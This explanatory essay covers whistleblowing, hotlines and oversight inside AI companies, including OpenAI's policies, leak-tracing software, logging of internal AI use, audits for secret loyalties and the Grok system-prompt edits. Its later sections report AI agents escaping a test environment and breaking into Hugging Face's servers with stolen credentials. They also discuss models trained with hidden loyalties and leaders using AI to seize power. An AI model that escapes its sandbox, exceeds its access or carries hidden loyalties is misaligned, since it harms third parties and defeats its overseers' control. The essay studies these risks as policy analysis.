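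But every report to the hotline is also potential evidence against the company. Stubben and Welch (2020) write in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that managers may see the system as "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation". This is Arlen's problem again, because a company with a complaint on file can't easily claim that it didn't know. If it cares only about legal costs, it may prefer to have a hotline that few people use.

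Managers can also have honest doubts about hotlines. Anonymous complaints may replace conversations that would have solved the problem sooner. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work may also file a frivolous complaint to get a whistleblower's legal protection.

A company with a weak hotline takes a risk, because an employee whose concern isn't addressed internally may go to the authorities. Whether the company benefits from taking that risk depends on how often employees do so and what the consequences are.

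### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees had exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The true share for employees may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who got the credit.

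Employees know the most because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, but they also have a lot to lose. In 45 percent of the cases that employees revealed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those whose names became public, 82 percent (14 people) said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that this percentage is based on only 17 people.

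Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample of employees who had sued companies for defrauding the government. More than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. These are the employees' own allegations, and people whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue. A typical company therefore probably treats someone who complains less badly than these numbers suggest, but the numbers are a fair guide to what an employee should expect if the complaint ends up in court.

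### How well hotlines work

Stubben and Welch analyzed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. Congress had required hotlines because of accounting fraud, but only 0.7 percent of the reports concerned accounting or finance. More than half were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and about 16 percent were about illegal or unethical business practices such as bribery.

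Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports, from a 2018 version of the study, that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent, according to SHRM's *Whistleblowers*.

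If hotlines caused these differences, most companies would be wrong to want a weak one. But hotlines may deserve only part of the credit, because managers who take complaints seriously probably receive more of them and also break the law less. On the other hand, companies with more misconduct should get more reports, which could hide some of the benefit. The average also reflects mainly personnel complaints. A company may save money by dealing with harassment early and still be worse off with a report of accounting fraud in its files.

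In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines by contacting nearly 250 companies with four inquiries. He asked what to do about supposed cases of manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10 percent didn't respond promptly.

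Calls to most whistleblower hotlines are answered, which counts against the view that the hotlines are all for show. When a hotline doesn't work, the company didn't necessarily intend it. An auditor's usual duties don't include checking that the phone works, and regulators haven't historically checked, so a company may not notice the problem for years.

In the 2018 version of Soltes's study, about 13 percent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. These tended to be companies with more recent regulatory violations or with characteristics that predict weak internal controls. One would expect this if companies with more to hide made reporting harder, but a company that has just been in trouble might also want whistleblowers' names so that it can investigate properly.

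Answering a report is also much easier than acting on it. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, where nobody adequately investigated the more than 100 fraud allegations that the hotline received each year before 2014. More than seven calls over two years could have led ADT to a theft scheme that cost it more than $100,000. If ADT had followed up on the first call, the loss might have been $7,000. Wells Fargo's hotline also received many reports about fake accounts, and officers did not follow up on them.

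Soltes suggests that investigators call a company's hotline before giving the company credit for having one. This would be a cheaper version of the back-checks in Gujarat. It would detect the disconnected phones but not ADT's problem, because a caller can't tell what happens to a report after someone takes it down.

### Paying people to report

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so fraud there is more likely to qualify for a reward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained when they controlled for some differences between industries, but healthcare workers might have other reasons to speak up, such as a duty to patients.

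Three appeals-court decisions raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in the districts under each court. Dey and colleagues used more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to compare those districts with the rest of the country before and after each decision. Higher rewards led to 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that settled rose by 3 percent. If the money had mainly attracted meritless claims, that share should have fallen.

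The SEC has had a similar program since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected.

Companies worry that employees will take their evidence straight to the government to collect a reward. In some cases this would be a loss, because a company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can, and a colleague may be able to explain why something that looks like fraud isn't.

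The data provide little support for this worry. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing did not fall when rewards rose. An earlier version of the study, by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), put that share at about half. The share was lower at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate. Employees there seem to have skipped the internal channel because they expected little from it. Soltes cites a 2018 SEC figure that 83 percent of people who reported to the agency had already raised the matter internally. The SEC bases this kind of figure on employees who received awards, so the share may differ among all who send tips.

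Stubben and Welch, however, found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of hotline reports after the SEC began offering rewards. This is weak evidence that employees went to the SEC instead, because the share could also have fallen if other complaints increased. The court decisions are also inconclusive, since they raised existing rewards and can't show what happens when a government first introduces rewards.

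US law also gives employees a reason besides money to report outside their company. The Supreme Court held, in a case involving the company Digital Realty, that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation doesn't protect someone who reports only internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies, warns them about this ruling in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI also cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because if nine in ten whistleblowers start by telling their employer, they will account for nine in ten retaliation cases even when both routes are equally risky.

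Rewards seem to cover the average whistleblower's losses. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less than similar coworkers and could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 21 years of those losses. The income estimate is rough because it uses the median income of each person's neighborhood. The average reward is also misleading for someone deciding whether to sue, because only 30 percent of the cases in the 2019 version of the study ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers probably got nothing.

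### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company (a non-disparagement agreement) or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage. Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate, according to The Information.

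In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

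In Tirole's terms, OpenAI was buying silence very cheaply, because it offered employees equity they already owned. For an SEC reward to replace $2 million of lost equity, the agency would have to collect about $6.7 million if it paid the maximum of 30 percent, or $20 million if it paid 10 percent. An employee who thought the case had an even chance of succeeding would need twice as much. If the danger breaks no law, the SEC has no sanction from which to pay a reward.

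### What the companies promise now

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline, and states that staff can go to an outside authority at any time without informing the company.

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". If an engineer reports misconduct, such as a colleague stealing data, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gives it to an investigator with no conflict of interest, and normally sends the engineer an update within 30 days. If the investigator finds a violation, the colleague can face discipline.

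Now suppose the engineer thinks a new model needs another month of testing. The compliance team will consult experts and determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the matter. Otherwise it may take the issue to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a safety committee of the board. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

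OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating safety concerns differently from misconduct. People can disagree in good faith about how much testing a model needs, and it would be absurd to investigate every such disagreement as if it were theft. But the review covers who made a decision and what they knew, not whether the model is safe. It could find nothing wrong even if senior executives approved a dangerous release knowing all the facts. AIWI points out that the engineer also has no stated right to appeal or to take the matter to the board's committee.

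It can also be hard to tell which process applies. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, as a safety concern. An engineer who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose. Aviation's reporting committees had the same difficulty with "intentional disregard for safety". OpenAI could avoid this problem by investigating any breach of a written safety rule and deciding later whether it was intentional.

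Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models. Reports of a breach are easier to resolve because someone can compare what the company did with what it promised. But an employee who thinks the rules are too weak can't report that as a breach.

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. It found that the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations about the old one, though OpenAI told AIWI that it was already working on the changes. AIWI's remaining criticisms include that the policy lacks detail on how independent the compliance team is and doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the board how the system is used. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hadn't published their policies as of January 2026. The Information reported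 that one company, which AIWI didn't name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

AIWI also compared OpenAI's old policy with data from the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses the index to grade AI companies on safety, including how they handle whistleblowing. Grades like these depend heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves. A company can raise its grade with a well-written policy that it doesn't follow, and one with a good hotline but no published policy may look worse than it is. Soltes contacted public companies' hotlines to see what happened, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI companies.

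### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, the month it issued its new policy, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. In the previous weeks, she had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone.

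The timing is suspicious, but it fits both accounts. Objecting to a product shouldn't protect an executive from a genuine complaint of discrimination, and a company that wanted to remove a critic would have an incentive to give a different reason. It would help to know whether the male employee complained before or after she objected to the launch, who investigated the complaint, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who hadn't criticized its plans.

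Sayidali and colleagues include the case in a pattern of AI companies silencing their staff, and argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation sends a message to everyone still there. They are campaigning for stronger laws, and one of them, Karl Koch, also helps lead AIWI. Their point about the message doesn't depend on which account is true. An employee who can't tell whether the company punished a colleague for speaking up may decide not to do so herself. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 gave staff another reason to wonder whether the company retaliates.

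OpenAI can't easily clear this up, because publishing the evidence could violate the privacy of the man who complained. The company's policy doesn't provide for an outside investigator, who could examine the personnel file confidentially and publish only a conclusion.

### How many people stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

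The headline figure of 82 percent would include someone who doubted a sales claim about accuracy and kept quiet, even if that happened only once, years ago. It therefore doesn't show that 82 percent have concealed a danger. Its meaning also depends on whom Movchan asked, because "AI workers" could mean researchers at the leading laboratories or programmers at any company that sells a chatbot.

A hotline that promises anonymity addresses employees' fear of being blacklisted, if they believe the promise. It is harder to believe when the company also uses software to hunt for leaks, or when only a few people knew the reported fact. The fear of losing equity is simpler to address, because a company can promise in the contract never to cancel shares that an employee has already earned.

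### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of some law, but an AI company could do something very dangerous without breaking any. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's law as an exception among state laws because it covers more than legal violations.

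California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills this gap. It protects some employees of the largest developers when they report a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expected a model to break into another company's computers and do $20 million of damage might not be protected. An executive worried about the effect of sexual content on children probably would not be either.

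The law also protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. A salesperson who overhears that a test failed may therefore have no protection under the law. OpenAI lets all its staff use its anonymous channel, but a company's policy doesn't necessarily give employees rights they can enforce in court.

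SB 53 does more for the internal channel. Companies must send the whistleblower monthly updates, report on the channel to officers and directors every quarter, and use a separate process when a complaint concerns senior leaders. These duties are sensible, and the rule about leaders covers the case where an internal channel is most likely to fail. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention these duties, although AIWI notes that the company may be carrying them out anyway.

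The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. The protections cover people such as contractors, job applicants and former employees. They also apply to someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The report must concern a breach of EU law, but this requirement matters less than in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach.

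The main US proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and a company couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would offer nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Congress had passed neither proposal by late August.

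The broader standard would produce some disputes that SB 53 avoids. An employee who loses an argument about a release could call the release dangerous and then claim retaliation after a bad performance review. The word "specific" should exclude vague fears, but courts would have to decide many cases in between. These disputes seem worth accepting, because by the time a danger is clearly catastrophic, it may be too late to warn anyone.

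But protection might not change behavior much. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence that the protection for employees in Sarbanes-Oxley changed how often they revealed fraud. They had only a couple of years of data after the law passed, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, a ban on retaliation helps only after the employee has lost the job and can prove why, and the January case shows how hard that can be to prove.

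### The objection about trade secrets

According to The Information, several AI companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that it could expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, because an employee who tells a newspaper how a safeguard fails may also be telling people who want to get around it. A rival could also learn a great deal from a detailed complaint about how a company trains its models.

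The objection is much weaker against confidential reports to the government. Federal trade secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to officials to report a suspected violation of law. Extending that immunity to reports of serious dangers would be a fairly small change. Officials can leak too, however, and an agency would need secure systems and staff who understand what they receive. OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to outside authorities without notifying the company, so it has apparently accepted some of this risk.

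Lawmakers could test whether a company's trade secret objection is sincere by proposing a bill that protects only confidential reports to a designated agency and penalizes officials who leak. Supporting this bill would show that the company had been worried about secrets, and a company that still opposed it would need another argument.

Such a law would leave out people who want to warn the public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employees at Google DeepMind's London offices were complaining about legally binding limits on what they could say in public. A confidential channel wouldn't satisfy them, and it would do little good if the agency ignored the reports it received. The European rule handles this fairly well, because it protects most employees who go to the press only after the official channels have failed.

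## Monitoring staff and leaders inside AI companies

OpenAI offers its staff an anonymous hotline, but it reportedly has software that helps it work out who has been talking to reporters. In February 2026 The Information reported that the security team feeds news stories about OpenAI's internal affairs into a special version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the software finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

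Protecting trade secrets and customers' data is a legitimate reason to trace leaks. But the software would presumably work just as well for identifying an employee who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

Access to a leaked document doesn't prove that someone leaked it. Suppose 200 people could open a memo and one of them leaked it. Without other evidence, each has a 1 in 200 chance of being the source. If the same person then leaks a file that only ten of the 200 could open, the chance for each of those ten rises to 1 in 10. That justifies questioning them, but nine of the ten are innocent, and the company may suspect whichever of them has complained about safety.

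The same records could show which executive decided to skip the test. It is unclear from the reporting whether the software covers executives' messages or who decides which leaks to trace. Security staff ultimately work for the executives, so they seem unlikely to pursue a leak that an executive made on purpose. But there is no sign that anyone has asked OpenAI's leaders to accept the kind of monitoring they apply to staff, so we can't conclude that they have refused it.

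Researchers have proposed two tools that could implicate an AI company's leaders: complete logs of how people use AI inside the company, and audits of its models for hidden loyalties.

### Logs of internal AI use

Staff at AI companies use models that the public can't, including unreleased ones and versions with few safety restrictions. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that companies should log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyze the logs and follow up on worrying patterns, because the AI might misbehave, for example while writing the code that keeps it secure. But a log contains the request as well as the answer, so it can also expose a person who misuses the model.

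In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and co-authors argue for monitoring people inside AI companies. They worry that a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power, and that the head of an AI company would be well placed to do it. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the strongest models, arguing that this would make him more productive or reduce legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop him.

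One proposal is for AI companies to log internal use of their models and review it over time, alongside information about each user's role and duties. A single question about lobbying or a software vulnerability may be part of someone's job, so a reviewer often has to look at many sessions to recognize misuse.

Who reviews a flagged exchange matters a great deal. Suppose a chief executive asks an internal model to alter the training data so that the next model will favor him. A complete log contains the request, the answer, the time and the account, and screening software flags the exchange. If the person who decides what to do about it reports to the chief executive, that reviewer is in the position of Tirole's supervisor with evidence about his own boss. The flag should therefore go to someone the chief executive doesn't control, such as an internal auditor who answers to the board. The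 chief executive also shouldn't be able to turn off the logging or delete entries.

Monitoring leaders closely might add little work for reviewers. Suppose 5,000 employees each send 200 requests a day, and the software flags one in 10,000. Reviewers get 100 flags a day. If only 50 people have the authority to change how the company trains its models, they account for about one of those flags. Flagging their requests at 20 times that rate would add only 19 flags a day. These numbers are invented, and an executive who directs thousands of AI agents would produce far more requests, but it makes sense to monitor most closely the few people who could do the most damage.

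Executives can reasonably object that they ask models about lawsuits, layoffs and acquisitions. A log of those questions would be valuable to a thief and could help people who sue the company, as Meta's research did. The company could address much of the privacy problem by showing reviewers only the flagged exchanges and binding them to confidentiality. This would reduce the legal risk less, since a court might still order the company to hand over the log.

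Some AI companies already monitor some internal use of their models. Five companies answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3. OpenAI said it monitors all its standard internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. Another model reads each agent's whole conversation and alerts staff if the agent's actions seem to conflict with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance policies. One other company said it keeps all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days and analyzes all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including harmful use.

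There is public evidence that companies have partly adopted internal logging, and none that any has refused it. It's much less clear that this monitoring would catch a leader. If an agent faithfully carries out an executive's improper order, its actions match what the user wanted. OpenAI's check for policy violations might still catch the order, if the policies cover it and apply to executives. The survey's questions about internal use didn't cover whether executives are monitored or who reviews the results, and neither company volunteered the information.

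### Audits for secret loyalties

A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone trained it to advance the interests of a particular person or organization and hid this from the people who use or check it. For example, a model that analyzes intelligence for a government might overlook evidence against the head of the company that built it. There is no public evidence that any AI company has built such a model.

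Davidson and co-authors think company leaders are the people most likely to train a secret loyalty into a major AI model. When they wrote, in April 2025, this would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the work of building new models. A chief executive could eventually have AI systems do the work, with no engineer involved who might refuse or tell a reporter. Because each generation of models helps build the next, the loyalty could spread to later models, including ones that armed forces use.

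Oversight has often depended on people willing to talk, as in Vallejo and at Meta. An AI company that replaces most of its engineers with AI would have fewer such people, so it would need better records.

Secret loyalties are hard to find from outside, so auditors need the company's training data and its records of how it built the model. Forethought recommends that they also get access to the model's internal workings, the training code and the history of changes to that code. It prefers independent auditors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own team could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. This is better than no audit, but the most sensitive evidence stays with people who work for the executives it might implicate.

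The company can also make secret loyalties harder to create. Davidson and co-authors suggest having different teams control different stages of development and having several people review all the code. The company could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. This can reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty that was already there. All these measures have to work against the most senior executives, who can usually get permissions that other employees can't.

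Researchers who set out a technical agenda for the problem in 2026 likewise want access limits to apply to executives. They also propose testing whether a model treats particular people differently from comparable ones. An auditor could ask the model to summarize a damaging news story about the company's chief executive, then change the name to another executive's and ask again. These methods are still immature, so the researchers call for test models with known loyalties to show how well auditors can find them.

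Favoritism by a model wouldn't prove that anyone intended it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior but said it was unintended and arose because the model could identify xAI as its maker. Auditors would need the training records to check such an explanation.

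A leader determined to seize power might abolish these controls. Davidson and co-authors accept this but argue that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. They also expect well-established controls that impose little burden to be harder to remove, because a leader would have to justify the change to others. If so, companies should adopt the controls early, while their leaders have nothing to hide and less reason to object.

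There seems to be no public record of a company refusing an audit for secret loyalties, or of one publishing an audit that considered loyalty to its own leaders. Companies may be doing such audits privately. Anthropic took a related step in January 2026, when it published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. According to the Future of Life Institute, Claude may refuse instructions to help someone seek power illegitimately, even if they come from Anthropic. Davidson and co-authors recommend rules of this kind. But the constitution describes what Anthropic intends, and checking whether someone had trained Claude to make an exception would take an audit.

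### The unauthorized changes to Grok

A company can also change how a chatbot behaves by editing its system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. This is much easier than retraining a model, and it is also easier to detect if outsiders can read the prompt.

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code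 reviewers had missed the change.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system was working, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read. He was partly right, since the public found the problem quickly, but the internal review had failed.

xAI's review process failed again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had circumvented the review process.

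This time xAI didn't blame a particular kind of employee. It never disclosed who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok told users that its instructions required it to accept claims of white genocide as real, but chatbots often invent details about their instructions.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. Grok has contradicted Musk many times, including on immigration, so any meddling can't have been very thorough. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered either change. Babuschkin said the employee who made the February change had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". If that's true, the employee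 was trying to protect the company or its owner without being asked.

xAI's records should show which account made each change and whether anyone approved it, and staff messages might show whether anyone had asked for it. An outsider who read them could have confirmed that Musk wasn't involved, which would have been far more convincing than a cofounder's word. xAI said it had investigated the May change thoroughly, but the company ran that investigation itself.

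After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did start publishing prompts, but within two months there was a gap. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text had never appeared in the published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He recommended that xAI make the public copy update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. As with exemptions for absent nurses in India, the fix is to remove someone's discretion.

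Later accounts disagree on whether xAI kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI in November with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The institute's 2026 index repeated this but gave December 2025 as the date of the last update, about six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. In April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's archive or no longer counted it. The six-month gap breaks the promise only if xAI changed its prompts during that time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

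No public evidence shows whether xAI kept the other two promises, and the company didn't answer the institute's survey. The index reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the people who watch for bad answers could work elsewhere in the company.

xAI also looks worse than some of its rivals partly because it revealed more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't publish the system prompts of their deployed models, according to the index. If someone at one of those companies added a line to protect the chief executive, users would have a harder time finding it.

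### Who would look for loyalty to the government

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that US agencies have an incentive to look for only some of the secret loyalties that the AI they use might have. Testers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the National Security Agency and other agencies would want to know if a model favored its developer or a foreign power. But they all work for the executive branch, so they have no incentive to look for loyalty to the president or their other superiors.

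The executive branch also has a lot of power over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. Other departments grant export licenses for chips, bring antitrust cases and decide which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Officials might not have to ask for favorable treatment, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.

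Officials have little incentive to expose a hidden loyalty in an AI model, but some would report it out of duty, even though they could lose their jobs. A new administration would also have a strong reason to look for loyalty to the previous one. Companies could make that search possible by keeping old models and their training records for several years.

The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in Congress's Government Accountability Office. It would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, report to Congress, and publish its results where possible. This would help, but the evaluator would have little incentive to look for loyalty to congressional leaders, and the president's party may control Congress. Several evaluators with different bosses would be safer than one. Davidson and co-authors also recommend that governments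 buy AI for critical systems from several companies, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's models can't affect all of those systems.

Since Congress moves slowly, the foundation also wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models now. Congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public, so those audits would cover the models their staff rely on.

AI companies might even welcome audits. If officials pressed a company to make its model favor them, the company could answer that auditors would find out. That answer is credible only if the audits are likely to detect such favoritism, so a company that wants this protection has a reason to let auditors see its training data and records.

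## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

An outside evaluator with access to an AI company's logs still needs employees to explain them and point out what is missing. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

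### The break-in and METR's inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in search of information that would help with their task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research for an independent assessment. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days in OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They published their 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's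 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered seven questions about the agents, within dates that OpenAI chose. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, or a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's systems. METR therefore examined what the agents did, not whether any manager at OpenAI had been careless.

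OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions other than in the places marked in the report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

METR also admits to a conflict of interest. It depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without this conflict.

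### How OpenAI disclosed the incidents

According to the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. In September the public learned of further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The company also refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked.

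Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the delays without explaining them, saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." OpenAI may have had a good reason, since it takes time to work out what hundreds of agents did, and METR found that the company's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was still changing in August. But OpenAI could have told Congress what it knew so far.

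Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and were arguing against self-regulation, so they had little reason to look for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly. OpenAI did volunteer some embarrassing facts. It described the break-in to its systems in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and it gave METR more data than it had first planned. Still, if a company tends to announce incidents after someone else finds them, outsiders depend more on employees who are willing to disclose them.

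### The dismissals

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers. The report came less than three weeks after Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

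In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Early reports suggested that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organization (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

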